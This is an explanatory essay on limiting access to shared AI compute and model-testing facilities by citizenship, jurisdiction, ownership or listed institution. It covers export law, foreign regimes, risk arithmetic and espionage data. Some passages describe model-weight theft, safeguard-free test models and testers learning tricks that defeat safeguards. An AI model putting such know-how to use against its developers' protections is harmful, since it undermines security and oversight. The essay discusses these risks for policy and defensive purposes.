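# Nationality and Jurisdiction Limits on Shared AI Computing and Model-Testing Facilities

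## What AI developers share and what an access rule protects

Nationality and jurisdiction limits on shared AI facilities determine who may use a shared computer or examine an unreleased AI model, based on a person's citizenship or the country where a person or institution works. Governments set many of these limits through export controls or funding conditions, and facility operators apply them. Recent American examples include a June 2026 order to the AI developer Anthropic, a November 2026 rule on remote computing, and the eligibility rules of ACCESS, the national programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers. The limits are meant to keep rival states, and people working for them, from obtaining something that matters to national security, but they also exclude scientists and safety testers who intend no harm.

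Organisations share equipment because it is expensive and scarce. Training a large AI model and then running it for users takes thousands of specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and few organisations own as many as they want. Shared compute is computing power that several organisations use, whether from a public supercomputer or a rented data centre. Evaluation infrastructure is the model access, test sets, software and secure machines that testers use to measure what a model can do and how safe it is.

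### The facilities

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US public scheme that gives academics computing they would struggle to pay for. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center will jointly run its new operations centre. NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024. Much of what it provides belongs to other organisations. NSF's list of pilot contributions includes time on the Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer, $20 million in cloud credits offered by Microsoft, and access to Anthropic's Claude model, offered to ten climate researchers. A rule written for "NAIRR users" would therefore cover both people running jobs on a government machine and people who only type questions into a commercial chatbot.

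Companies rent from each other on a far larger scale. In May 2026 Anthropic took all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic has since expanded the deal, agreeing to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX computing into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Google has also contracted with SpaceX for roughly 110,000 GPUs, with payments starting in October 2026, according to Mathur's *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord* (2026). SpaceX competes with both companies. It told investors in its prospectus that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while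 selling Anthropic capacity across both sites, according to a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

For model testing, the current American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI developers give CAISI pre-release access, meaning permission to examine a model before its release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, if it refuses to answer questions about them. Experts from other agencies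 may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gives away its testing software, Inspect. Evaluation infrastructure therefore ranges from free software to classified rooms, and access rules can do little to protect software that anyone can download.

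### What an adversary could take

An access rule for a shared computing or model-testing facility may protect computing time, model weights, the dangerous knowledge that a test can draw out of a model, or the security of the facility itself. An adversary would use different methods to get at each of these.

| Asset | An ordinary login | Questions put to a model | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|
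| Computing time | Enough | Enough to use up a little | Unnecessary |
| Model weights | Enough only if the account can read or copy the weight files | Not enough | Enough only with control of the machines that hold them |
| Dangerous knowledge | Enough only if the account reaches a model under test, or the test files | Enough | Unnecessary, though screens and talk give some away |
| Security of the facility | A foothold; the intruder still needs a software flaw or an administrator's rights | Rarely enough | Often enough |

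Computing time is the simplest thing AI developers share. A person with a login uploads a program, waits in the queue and collects the result. An adversary with access can train or run its own models, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warned that rivals could use machines lent for safety experiments to develop deliberately harmful systems.

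Time on good chips is also worth money. The hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. SpaceX originally charged Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $3,850 per GPU a month, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. At that price, an intruder who ran 100 of them for a month would take roughly $385,000 worth of service. That is a real loss to whoever paid for the machines, but a small sum for a state. Stolen computing time becomes a security problem when there is enough of it to train something the adversary could not have trained elsewhere, and an ordinary university allocation is probably far too small for that.

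A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The research organisation RAND warned in 2024 that an attacker who compromised them could directly exploit the core of a developer's work. An adversary with a copy can run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot see logs or suspend accounts, and can train away the model's refusals. An operator who discovers a stolen computing account can stop the loss of computing time by closing it, but this does not recover any weights already copied through the account.

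Few people at a shared facility can reach a model's weights. Ordinary users have no permission to read another organisation's files, and testers can do a great deal without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, a tester asks questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A tester can use these to work out details of the model's size and architecture, which are commercially sensitive but reveal far less than the weights would. White-box access opens all of the internals and lets the tester retrain the model. This raises the risk of theft, though Charnock and colleagues think developers can offer some white-box access through a controlled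 interface that never gives the tester the weights.

People without an account may also attack the weights. RAND's team catalogued 38 distinct ways to do so, open in varying degrees to anyone from opportunistic criminals to state agencies, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A developer that rents computers must also guard against the owner's staff. To serve Claude's subscribers from Colossus 1, Anthropic has to load Claude's weights onto machines that a competitor owns. Anthropic keeps legal ownership of its models there, as Tesla Mag reported, but their secrecy depends on technical controls and on who has physical access to the hardware. A rule about customers' citizenship doesn't cover the technicians who work on that hardware.

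A tester can get dangerous knowledge from a model just by asking it questions. Government testers probe models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and they often want a "helpful-only" version, one that does not refuse. A malicious tester could misuse that version; Charnock and colleagues give the example of a tester who wants help with a cyberattack. The useful answer may fit on a page, and the tester can memorize it and leave the building. How much an adversary gains depends on what it can already get elsewhere, because an answer that any released model would give provides nothing new.

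Besides seeing hazardous answers, testers who can retrain a model or inspect its safety filters learn which tricks defeat its safeguards, and some of those tricks may still work on the public version. They also learn elicitation techniques, the methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give a mild example, the instruction to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some products. They add that an adversary can use a good test of a dangerous capability to measure progress in building it. Working out how an AI model could contribute to an attack often takes highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might follow them, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Someone who could read the files containing that information might learn something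 useful without ever querying a model. Tests for biased or false output carry much less of this risk, so a rule should not treat all model testing alike.

The security of the facility matters mostly because it protects everything else. An adversary who plants a hidden way in, or backdoor, can return later for computing time, model weights or test results. Bucknall and colleagues raise this risk for infrastructure that rivals build together and for joint testing in which visitors get privileged access to the test systems. They also note that an inspector who enters a data centre for a legitimate purpose could learn what hardware it uses, where that hardware is weak and what security systems protect it.

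Physical presence matters more here than anywhere else, and it exposes know-how as well as machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how the techniques behind AI progress leak out of companies. These techniques matter because better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer can lock weights on a few servers, but a visitor can pick up a technique from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so someone with no account could leave with more than a user with a thousand GPU-hours. Experts consulted for the study rated human spying and other threats outside computing as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

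Facilities also differ widely in their basic security. In the spring of 2026, a scout for the broker SF Compute found AI servers inside what looked like a converted chicken coop, according to Hindustan Times, and some start-ups are desperate enough for chips to sign with providers that lack proper security. For such providers, improving security would be a more sensible first step than checking customers' passports.

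A graduate student who trains a weather model on 100 GPUs for a month uses a lot of computing time but learns nothing secret, because she brought her own code and data. A tester who puts 200 questions to an unreleased model with its safeguards off uses very little computing power but may see answers that the public cannot get. A cap on GPU-hours would stop the student but not the tester. A ban on certain citizenships would stop whichever of them held a barred citizenship, regardless of what they were using the facility for.

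### Kinds of rule, and an example facility

A nationality rule restricts access based on a person's citizenship. A jurisdiction rule restricts access based on the country where a user, an institution or the institution's owner is based. A list rule restricts access based on ties to an organisation that a government has named on a list, such as the Entity List, the US register of organisations to which exports need a licence.

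The NAIRR pilot used a jurisdiction rule. Its call for proposals was open to researchers based in the United States at US institutions, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although individual machines could have their own conditions. Under the general rule, an Iranian citizen at a university in Ohio could apply, but an American at a laboratory in Toronto could not. A nationality rule aimed at Iran would reverse both results. Neither rule depends on what the applicant could access once admitted.

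Suppose a facility has 5,000 users, of whom 250 are citizens of countries that a government has named as a concern. Most users only run computing jobs, some test unreleased models, and a few have accounts that can move model weights. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A nationality rule that bars the 250 closes 5 percent of the accounts, but how much it reduces risk depends on what those accounts can do. If all 250 only run jobs, the ban protects some computing time and does very little to protect the weights or the test results. If one of the 250 can move weights, nearly all of the ban's benefit for the weights comes from removing that person. The operator could get the same benefit by changing one permission, and the other 249 could keep working. Still, the operator may be wrong about how far an ordinary login can reach, and a determined intruder needs only one account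 to start from, so having fewer accounts held by people the operator has doubts about is of some value even when none of the accounts looks dangerous.

A limit by country is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes. It prevents only the thefts and leaks that would have come through the excluded people and that nobody then commits by another route. The harms include losing the research those people would have done, spending staff time on checking everyone else, and leaving undetected the dangerous flaws in new models that an excluded tester would have found.

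## Choosing the test: citizenship, country, ownership or named institution

A rule that limits access by country must specify what ties a user to a country. The operator can check which passport the user holds, where they live, or where their connection comes from. It can also check where the user's organisation is based, where that organisation's owner is based, or whether a government has put the organisation on a list. A rule based on citizenship is a nationality rule, one based on ties to listed organisations is a list rule, and one based on any of the other four tests is a jurisdiction rule.

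Some of these tests are much easier to check than others. Citizenship is fairly easy because passports are hard to forge and people seldom change citizenship. Location is harder because users can make up an address, and someone in Shanghai can appear to log in from Frankfurt by using a virtual private network, which relays internet traffic through another country. An institution's home country is usually public knowledge, but finding a company's owner may mean tracing shares through several other companies. The operator mostly depends on users to admit ties to a listed organisation.

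### Five applicants

Suppose a US facility wants to keep out anyone who would pass what they obtain there to the Chinese state. Five people apply:

- **Ohio:** a Chinese citizen on a student visa, who is doing a PhD at a US university.
- **Boston:** an American citizen who works remotely for a Beijing institute on the Entity List, and applies as its employee.
- **London:** a British citizen who tests models for UK AISI.
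- **Toronto:** a Canadian engineer at the Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The parent company is on the Entity List, but the subsidiary is not.
- **Shanghai:** a woman born in China, an American citizen for ten years, who works in a US firm's local office.

In this example, the Boston and Toronto applicants would hand over whatever their employers asked for, and the other three would hand over nothing. In the table, "wrongly bars" means that a test excludes a harmless applicant, and "misses" means that it admits a risky one.

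| Test | Ohio | Boston | London | Toronto | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese citizens | Wrongly bars | Misses | Admits | Misses | Admits |
| Admit only US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees | Wrongly bars | Misses | Wrongly bars | Bars | Admits |
| Bar residents of China | Admits | Misses | Admits | Misses | Wrongly bars |
| Bar logins from China | Admits | Misses | Admits | Misses | Wrongly bars |
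| Bar institutions based in China | Admits | Bars | Admits | Misses | Admits |
| Bar institutions with a majority Chinese owner | Admits | Bars | Admits | Bars | Admits |
| Bar ties to listed organisations | Admits | Bars | Admits | Misses, unless the list extends to subsidiaries | Admits |

Barring Chinese citizens gives the wrong answer for three of the five. Admitting only Americans and protected residents does no better. It stops the Toronto engineer for a reason unrelated to his employer, so an American colleague from the same subsidiary would get in. This rule also shuts out allies. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so on its face it applied to a British official as much as to a Chinese one.

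The Shanghai applicant is harmless, but her location may still pose a risk. If she downloads model weights to a laptop there, the Chinese authorities can seize the laptop whatever passport she holds. A login test is therefore worth having for files that must not leave the country. It is also easy to apply, since software can check every connection. However, it makes little sense for a user who only wants to run a weather model, and users can evade it with a virtual private network.

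The ownership test makes no mistakes in the table, but that result depends on the assumption that the danger comes through employers. If Chinese security officials had instead threatened the Ohio student's parents and told her to copy an unreleased model's answers, only the two citizenship tests would stop her.

### Can a state compel its citizens anywhere?

That threat is the main argument for a citizenship test. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) makes a similar argument about companies. Those controlled by authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and they struggle to refuse wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens as well as organisations to assist with intelligence work. A government can also refuse to renew a citizen's passport,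 or prosecute her when she comes home.

The argument is a good one, but it isn't specific to citizenship. A state's hold over someone abroad comes mostly from family, property, money and plans to return. The naturalised American in Shanghai may have parents in China too, and a Chinese citizen who left as a child may have nobody there. Citizenship is a rough proxy for these ties, but an operator can check it on a document without investigating anyone's private life.

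A state can compel a person to hand over only what that person can access, so compulsion is a much smaller worry with someone who only runs computing jobs.

The compulsion argument is stronger for organisations. A parent company can appoint a subsidiary's managers, set their pay and order them to hand over files without threatening anyone. This is a reason to use an ownership test when the customer is a company. Testing only the institution's home country is simpler, but it still allows access through a subsidiary in Toronto. A list test makes sense when a government has evidence about particular organisations and doesn't want to restrict others, though it can't stop an organisation that hasn't been listed yet.

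### How the US deemed export rule assigns a nationality

For decades, American export law has had rules for deciding which country a person belongs to. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an Iranian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Iran, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Its current regulation, *Part 734*, and its older *Deemed Export FAQs* together give an organisation four steps.

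1. It checks whether it would release controlled technology or source code. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Letting someone inspect it or hear about it can count as a release. Handing over object code, the compiled form of software that a computer runs, is not a deemed export.
2. It checks whether the recipient is a foreign person. US citizens (including naturalised ones), permanent residents and protected refugees are not, so the rule does not apply to them.
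3. It assigns a foreign person to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
4. It checks whether sending the same technology to that country would need a licence. If so, and no exception applies, it must get a licence before the release.

Under the third step, an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, even while visiting the United States. He still counts as British if he later takes British citizenship and keeps his Indian passport. When someone's status is uncertain, for example because of possible links to a missile programme, BIS decides by comparing the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to each country.

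A person's employer can matter as well as their citizenship. Suppose an Indian scientist spends a sabbatical with an American host while still employed by an Indian organisation on the Entity List. A release of technology to him counts as a release to that organisation, so the host needs a licence even for technology it could share with other Indians without one. If he had resigned, the host would treat him like any other Indian citizen.

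Under the deemed export rule, the Ohio student counts as Chinese until she gets a green card, after which the rule no longer applies to her. The rule does not cover the Boston applicant, because he is American, although he would need a licence to send controlled technology to Beijing. Nor does it apply to the Shanghai applicant, because sending technology to her there is an ordinary export to China.

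Going by the most recent status leaves a gap, since someone from a country of concern can acquire residence in a friendlier one. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department's inspector general wanted organisations to go by country of birth instead, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected the idea. BIS withdrew its proposed revision of the rule in May 2006 in a notice titled *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements*. A birth test would have closed the gap, but it would also have required a licence for a Canadian who was born in Iran and left as a baby.

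The separate US rules on arms exports are stricter. They count a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An American laboratory may therefore have to treat the same employee as a national of different countries, depending on what it shows her.

For shared computing, the analysis often ends at the first step. A user who runs her own program on a supercomputer does not usually learn how to build or maintain the machine, so the operator has released no controlled technology to her. However, Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, warns that the systems at its supercomputer centre, NERSC, include proprietary technology from the manufacturer Cray that foreign nationals cannot access without a licence.

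Export controls are harder to apply to model testing, because a model can produce controlled information that was never stored in a file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a chemical-weapons or cyber test could release such information to whoever runs it. Commerce's licence exceptions cover some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory may therefore have to keep Chinese employees off certain weapons-related model tests. For most other work, it can rely on a technology control plan, a written procedure governing who may access controlled technology.

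### The exemption for fundamental research

Most university science is exempt from these controls as fundamental research, which means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises from such research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. For example, a professor who develops a new training method with Chinese and Iranian students, intending to publish it, needs no licence for what they discover.

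The exemption covers the results of research but not controlled technology used in it. If the professor's group needs a chip maker's unpublished design data, the exemption does not allow her to show those data to the students. Similarly, if a developer gives an academic tester controlled technical details of an unreleased model, the exemption may cover the tester's findings but does not cover those details.

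The exemption also depends on the publication terms. Work still qualifies if a sponsor reviews the paper before publication solely to make sure that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor provided. If the developer can suppress the findings themselves, the researchers are no longer free to publish and the exemption does not apply. An outside tester should check which kind of control an access agreement gives the developer before signing it.

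Researchers lose the exemption if they accept citizenship-based limits on who may join the team, according to Berkeley Lab. Under the regulation, the results of government-funded work still qualify if the government imposed the limits and the researchers have complied with them and are free to publish. A university that bars certain nationalities on its own initiative, out of caution, does not have this protection and could bring its research under the controls it was trying to avoid. The University of California forbids citizenship restrictions on participation in its research, except for classified work at certain sites.

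### Three regimes in practice

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) uses citizenship to decide whom to check, not whom to exclude. It applies to foreign postgraduate students and researchers in sensitive technical subjects. Citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and the EU member states, are exempt. Everyone else needs a certificate unless their immigration status exempts them, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. Applicants describe their research and list their past studies, jobs, publications, funding sources and two referees, and officials then decide each case.

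The outcome of a citizenship test depends on its exemptions and on how it treats dual nationals. In Britain, people with indefinite leave to remain and researchers employed on a Global Talent visa need no certificate. A dual national is also exempt if one of her citizenships is on the list and she holds a valid passport from that country with a British visa linked to it. A woman born in Canada who later acquires Iranian citizenship is therefore exempt in Britain as a Canadian. Under the US deemed export rule she counts as Iranian, because the rule uses her most recent citizenship, and under the arms rules she counts as both.

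Checking individuals causes delay. A certificate takes at least 30 working days, with no fast track, and longer in complicated cases. A researcher needs a new one if her project's content changes. That wait is tolerable for a three-year PhD but would be unworkable for a government tester who gets a new model two weeks before release.

Since May 2024, Canada's federal research councils have refused to fund university projects that advance a sensitive technology if anyone working on the grant has ties to an institution on a government list, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023). A tie means holding a job or appointment there, doing research there, or accepting its money or in-kind support. The listed institutions were all Chinese, Russian or Iranian when the list was published, as JURIST's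 *Canada to stop funding foreign-affiliated research that threatens national security* (2024) reported, although the government calls the policy country-agnostic. The policy does not affect most citizens of those countries. For example, a Chinese student in Montreal with no such tie can join any project. The policy also applies to Canadians, so a Canadian professor with a part-time post at a listed university cannot join a sensitive project until he gives up that post.

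Only current ties to a listed institution count, so a student who graduated from one last year is eligible if she has no obligation to return. This is fair to people who chose their university at eighteen, and it lets them become eligible by resigning. But an adversary could send someone who formally cut her ties a week earlier.

The policy also separates using a technology from advancing it. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a social scientist who sorts data with AI. Her project is not sensitive, but if she makes advances in AI along the way, she must report them. The same distinction would exempt most users of a shared computer, though an operator would have to rely on users' descriptions of their projects. Canada also relies largely on what researchers report. Named researchers sign a statement, and officials check a small random sample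 of funded projects twice a year.

A test based on named institutions also depends on whose list the facility uses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is on a US sanctions list but not on Canada's. In briefing notes, the Government of Canada (2024) explained that the US listing arose from an entirely separate issue, and that Canada's public health agency would closely regulate any work with the institute anyway. A facility that copies another country's list adopts judgements made for another purpose.

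Anthropic's rule of September 2025 tests ownership. The company already refused service in certain regions, including China, but Chinese firms were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It now also refuses organisations controlled from those regions through ownership, including any that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. The Toronto subsidiary would therefore lose access, while the Ohio student would keep hers because the rule applies to organisations and doesn't consider individuals' citizenship.

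The US Treasury has long applied an ownership test to its sanctions lists, but the Commerce Department has been slower to adopt one for the Entity List. Traditionally, the restrictions on a listed company have not applied to its unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a rule extending them to foreign companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. It then suspended the rule, and the suspension now runs to January 10, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so it would cover a foreign company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. It would not cover a company just because a listed company controls it, for example by owning 45 percent and choosing the whole board. Nor would it cover a subsidiary incorporated in the United States. BIS's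 November 2026 rule on remote computing instead depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

### Legal limits on sorting people by nationality

In the United States, the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship, immigration status or national origin when they hire. Complying with export law does not excuse such discrimination. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over its hiring checks. Until at least September 2021, GM had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Export law did not require this, because permanent residents may see controlled technology without a licence. GM had also combined its export check with its check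 of new employees' right to work, and so demanded documents from non-citizens that it did not need.

An employer may still ask whether someone is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee to find out whether it needs an export licence. But it can't use export law as a reason to offer jobs only to people of certain citizenships, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Issues Guidance on Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* (2023), which advises keeping the two checks separate. Because the Act concerns employment, it protects a test engineer on a laboratory's payroll, but a visiting scientist who only wants an account on the supercomputer would probably need to rely on another law.

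Dutch courts have gone further and ruled against an access rule itself. In 2006 the UN Security Council told governments to prevent Iran from obtaining knowledge that could help it build nuclear weapons. The Netherlands responded by barring Iranian citizens from five nuclear sites and from parts of some master's degrees, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Iraanse studenten en gevoelige informatie*. A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all of Iranian origin, sued together with a campaign group. They won in the district court in 2010 and again on appeal in 2011. The appeal court noted that the UN resolution had not called for this exclusion, according to berthub.eu's *Gerechtshof*, a press release on the ruling. The government responded in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judgments were binding only with respect to the people who had sued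 and that it would keep applying the rule to other Iranians.

The Dutch Supreme Court ended that in December 2012 because the state had drawn a line by nationality without an objective and reasonable justification, which international human rights law forbids. The ruling leaves room for a better-justified nationality rule. Anyone drafting one for a Dutch facility would have to show why citizenship predicts the risk and why a test that singles out fewer innocent people would not work.

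The Dutch government didn't try to make that case. Its replacement rule, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013), required people of every nationality, including Dutch students, to get a permit, but for a much narrower set of subjects. The higher-education list had six entries, all at the technical university in Delft, including reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics and a student rocket project. The minister had to grant the permit unless he judged the risk of helping Iran's weapons programme unacceptably large.

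A facility can check everyone who has sensitive access, whatever their citizenship, without much work if few users have that access. Suppose that 60 of the example facility's 5,000 users can question unreleased models or move weights. Checking all 60 takes less work than checking the 250 citizens of named countries, and it includes the Americans and Britons who would go unchecked under a nationality rule. If 2,000 users had that kind of access, checking them all would take more work than checking the 250, and the pressure to select by citizenship would be much greater.

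The Netherlands is now having the same argument again over a law to screen researchers. A memo published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, shows that officials advised the education minister to drop the bill's original target group and screen everyone in high-risk units, regardless of nationality. Another government paper, in Officiële bekendmakingen, concluded that measures aimed only at people from outside the EU were too vulnerable to challenge in court. In a letter of June 11, 2026, the minister nonetheless promised a law to screen researchers and PhD students from outside the EU where necessary (Ministerie van OCW, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid*, 2026). The agency that would do the screening says it cannot start before 2028 (Ad Valvas, *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away*, 2026).

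## Estimating how much security a nationality rule adds

An operator can estimate how much loss a nationality rule prevents by multiplying three numbers:

reduction in expected loss = A × H × (1 − S)

Expected loss is the harm each possible theft or leak would do, multiplied by its probability and added up over a year. A is the share of that loss that comes through authorised users rather than hackers, burglars or a supplier's technicians. H is the share of hostile users the rule excludes. S is the substitution rate, the share of blocked attempts that go ahead by another route.

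### The example facility

Suppose that 5 of the example facility's 5,000 users are hostile, and that 3 of the 5 are among the 250 citizens of named countries. Suppose also that authorised users account for 40 percent of expected loss, and that half of the blocked attempts succeed by another route. With these invented figures, the rule would prevent 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 percent of expected loss. It would also exclude 247 harmless people, about 82 for each hostile person excluded.

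If the expected loss is 100 units, outsiders cause 60, which the rule doesn't affect. The two hostile users whom the rule misses cause 16. The three it excludes would have caused 24, but 12 of those units would still occur by other routes.

Suppose the operator instead monitors all 5,000 users, for example by logging file transfers and reviewing odd ones, and this stops 40 percent of misuse, whoever commits it. Monitoring then prevents 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of expected loss and excludes nobody. The nationality rule prevents 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − S) of expected loss, which equals 16 percent when S is one third. It therefore prevents more loss than monitoring only if less than a third of blocked attempts succeed by another route. This comparison does not depend on A, because both measures act only on authorised users.

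The comparison is fair only if the 40 percent already allows for substitution. If half the misuse that monitoring stops also moves elsewhere, monitoring prevents only 8 percent and the nationality rule does better. Monitoring may lead to less substitution, though. An excluded applicant knows immediately that he needs another plan, while a user caught by monitoring may be in custody, and any replacement who gets an account at the same facility faces the same monitoring. Still, a state that loses one agent can recruit another, so an operator should estimate substitution for both measures.

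If an operator already monitors everyone, adding the nationality rule raises the reduction from 16 percent to 18.4 percent when the blocked attempts move outside the facility. The reduction rises to 23.2 percent when they return through other accounts there, because monitoring then stops some of them. The rule therefore adds between 2.4 and 7.2 percentage points, less than the 12 it would provide alone.

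H should be a share of harm rather than a share of hostile users, because those users are unlikely to all do about the same harm. Suppose that one of the five hostile users can question unreleased models and accounts for 80 percent of the loss through users, while the other four can only run computing jobs and account for 5 percent each. If the rule excludes the first user and two of the others, H is 90 percent and the rule prevents 18 percent of expected loss. If it excludes three of the users who only run jobs, H is 15 percent and the rule prevents 3 percent. The operator therefore needs to know what each account can reach before it can estimate H.

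There seems to be no published estimate of A for AI facilities. A provider with servers in a poorly secured building probably loses most to break-ins, so A is small. In a locked test room with no internet connection, nearly all of the loss would come through people who are allowed inside, so A is close to 1. A also rises when defences against outsiders improve. If the example facility halved its losses to outsiders, from 60 units to 30, the nationality rule would still prevent 12 units of loss, but that would be 17 percent of the new total instead of 12 percent of the old one.

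### Who steals

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) provides the best public evidence on H. It counts spies on US soil from 1990 to 2019. Alex Nowrasteh directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes broad limits on Chinese immigration. He found 1,485 people whom American authorities had identified as spies, including some who had not yet faced trial. Of these, 815 had broken arms export laws, many of them to supply Mexican drug cartels, so the other 670 are a better guide for an AI facility.

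Of those 670 spies, 296 (44 percent) were born in the United States, 121 (18 percent) in China, 60 in Iran, 19 in Russia and 12 in Cuba. A rule barring everyone born in China, Iran, Russia or Cuba would have excluded 32 percent of the spies. With 32 percent in the formula instead of 60 percent, the reduction in expected loss at the example facility falls to about 6 percent.

However, many of the 670 weren't working for a rival state. The largest group, 177 people, consisted mainly of thieves who hoped to profit inside the United States and of whistleblowers. For an operator that worries mostly about China, the people who spied for China are more relevant. Of these 276 people, including the arms cases, 62 percent were born in China and 23.6 percent in the United States. Without the arms cases, the shares are 64 and 24 percent. The invented 60 percent is therefore close to the real share among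 those caught.

The share also depends on the target. Leaving out the arms cases, 79 of the 109 people who stole from companies or other private organisations for China's benefit were born there (72 percent), compared with 33 of the 66 who spied on the US government (50 percent). Theft from an AI developer is more like the first group, which strengthens the case for the rule. But Nowrasteh counted people by birthplace, and a nationality rule tests citizenship. Mozaffar Khazaee, who tried to send Iran material on the F-35 fighter's engines, was an American citizen born in Iran, so a ban on Iranian citizens would have missed him. H for a citizenship test is therefore lower than the birthplace figures, but the published tables can't be used to calculate how much lower.

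Identified spies are rare among both China-born and American-born people in the United States. Leaving out arms cases again, the annual chance of being an identified spy was about 1 in 614,000 for a China-born person and 1 in 25.8 million for someone born in America. The China-born were thus about 42 times as likely to be identified spies. At the China-born rate, a facility with 250 China-born users would expect one identified spy about every 2,450 years.

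That is surely too reassuring, because Nowrasteh's population figures include tourists and children, and a foreign intelligence service would much rather recruit someone with an account at an AI facility. If such a user is 100 times as likely to be a spy as the average China-born person in the country, the facility would expect one spy about every 25 years. The worked example assumes 3 at once, which requires either much heavier targeting or a lot of undetected spying.

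### What prosecution data leave out

These figures cover only people who were caught. As Nowrasteh told MIT Technology Review, nobody knows how many people have committed or attempted economic espionage. H will be wrong if the authorities are more likely to catch offenders from some groups than from others, and there are several reasons to think they are.

The number of spies caught from a country depends partly on how hard investigators look for them. American authorities identified 17 China-born spies between 1990 and 2003, and 167 between 2004 and 2019. China may have been spying more, or the government may have been looking harder, and the counts don't show how much each contributed. Prosecutors are also more lenient when the spying is for friendly countries. They rarely charged anyone over Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although the government claimed there was a lot of it.

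From 2018 to 2022 the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute Chinese economic spies. *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2020) reports that about 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This figure, often cited in support of nationality rules, is based on who prosecutors said would benefit and includes defendants of any citizenship.

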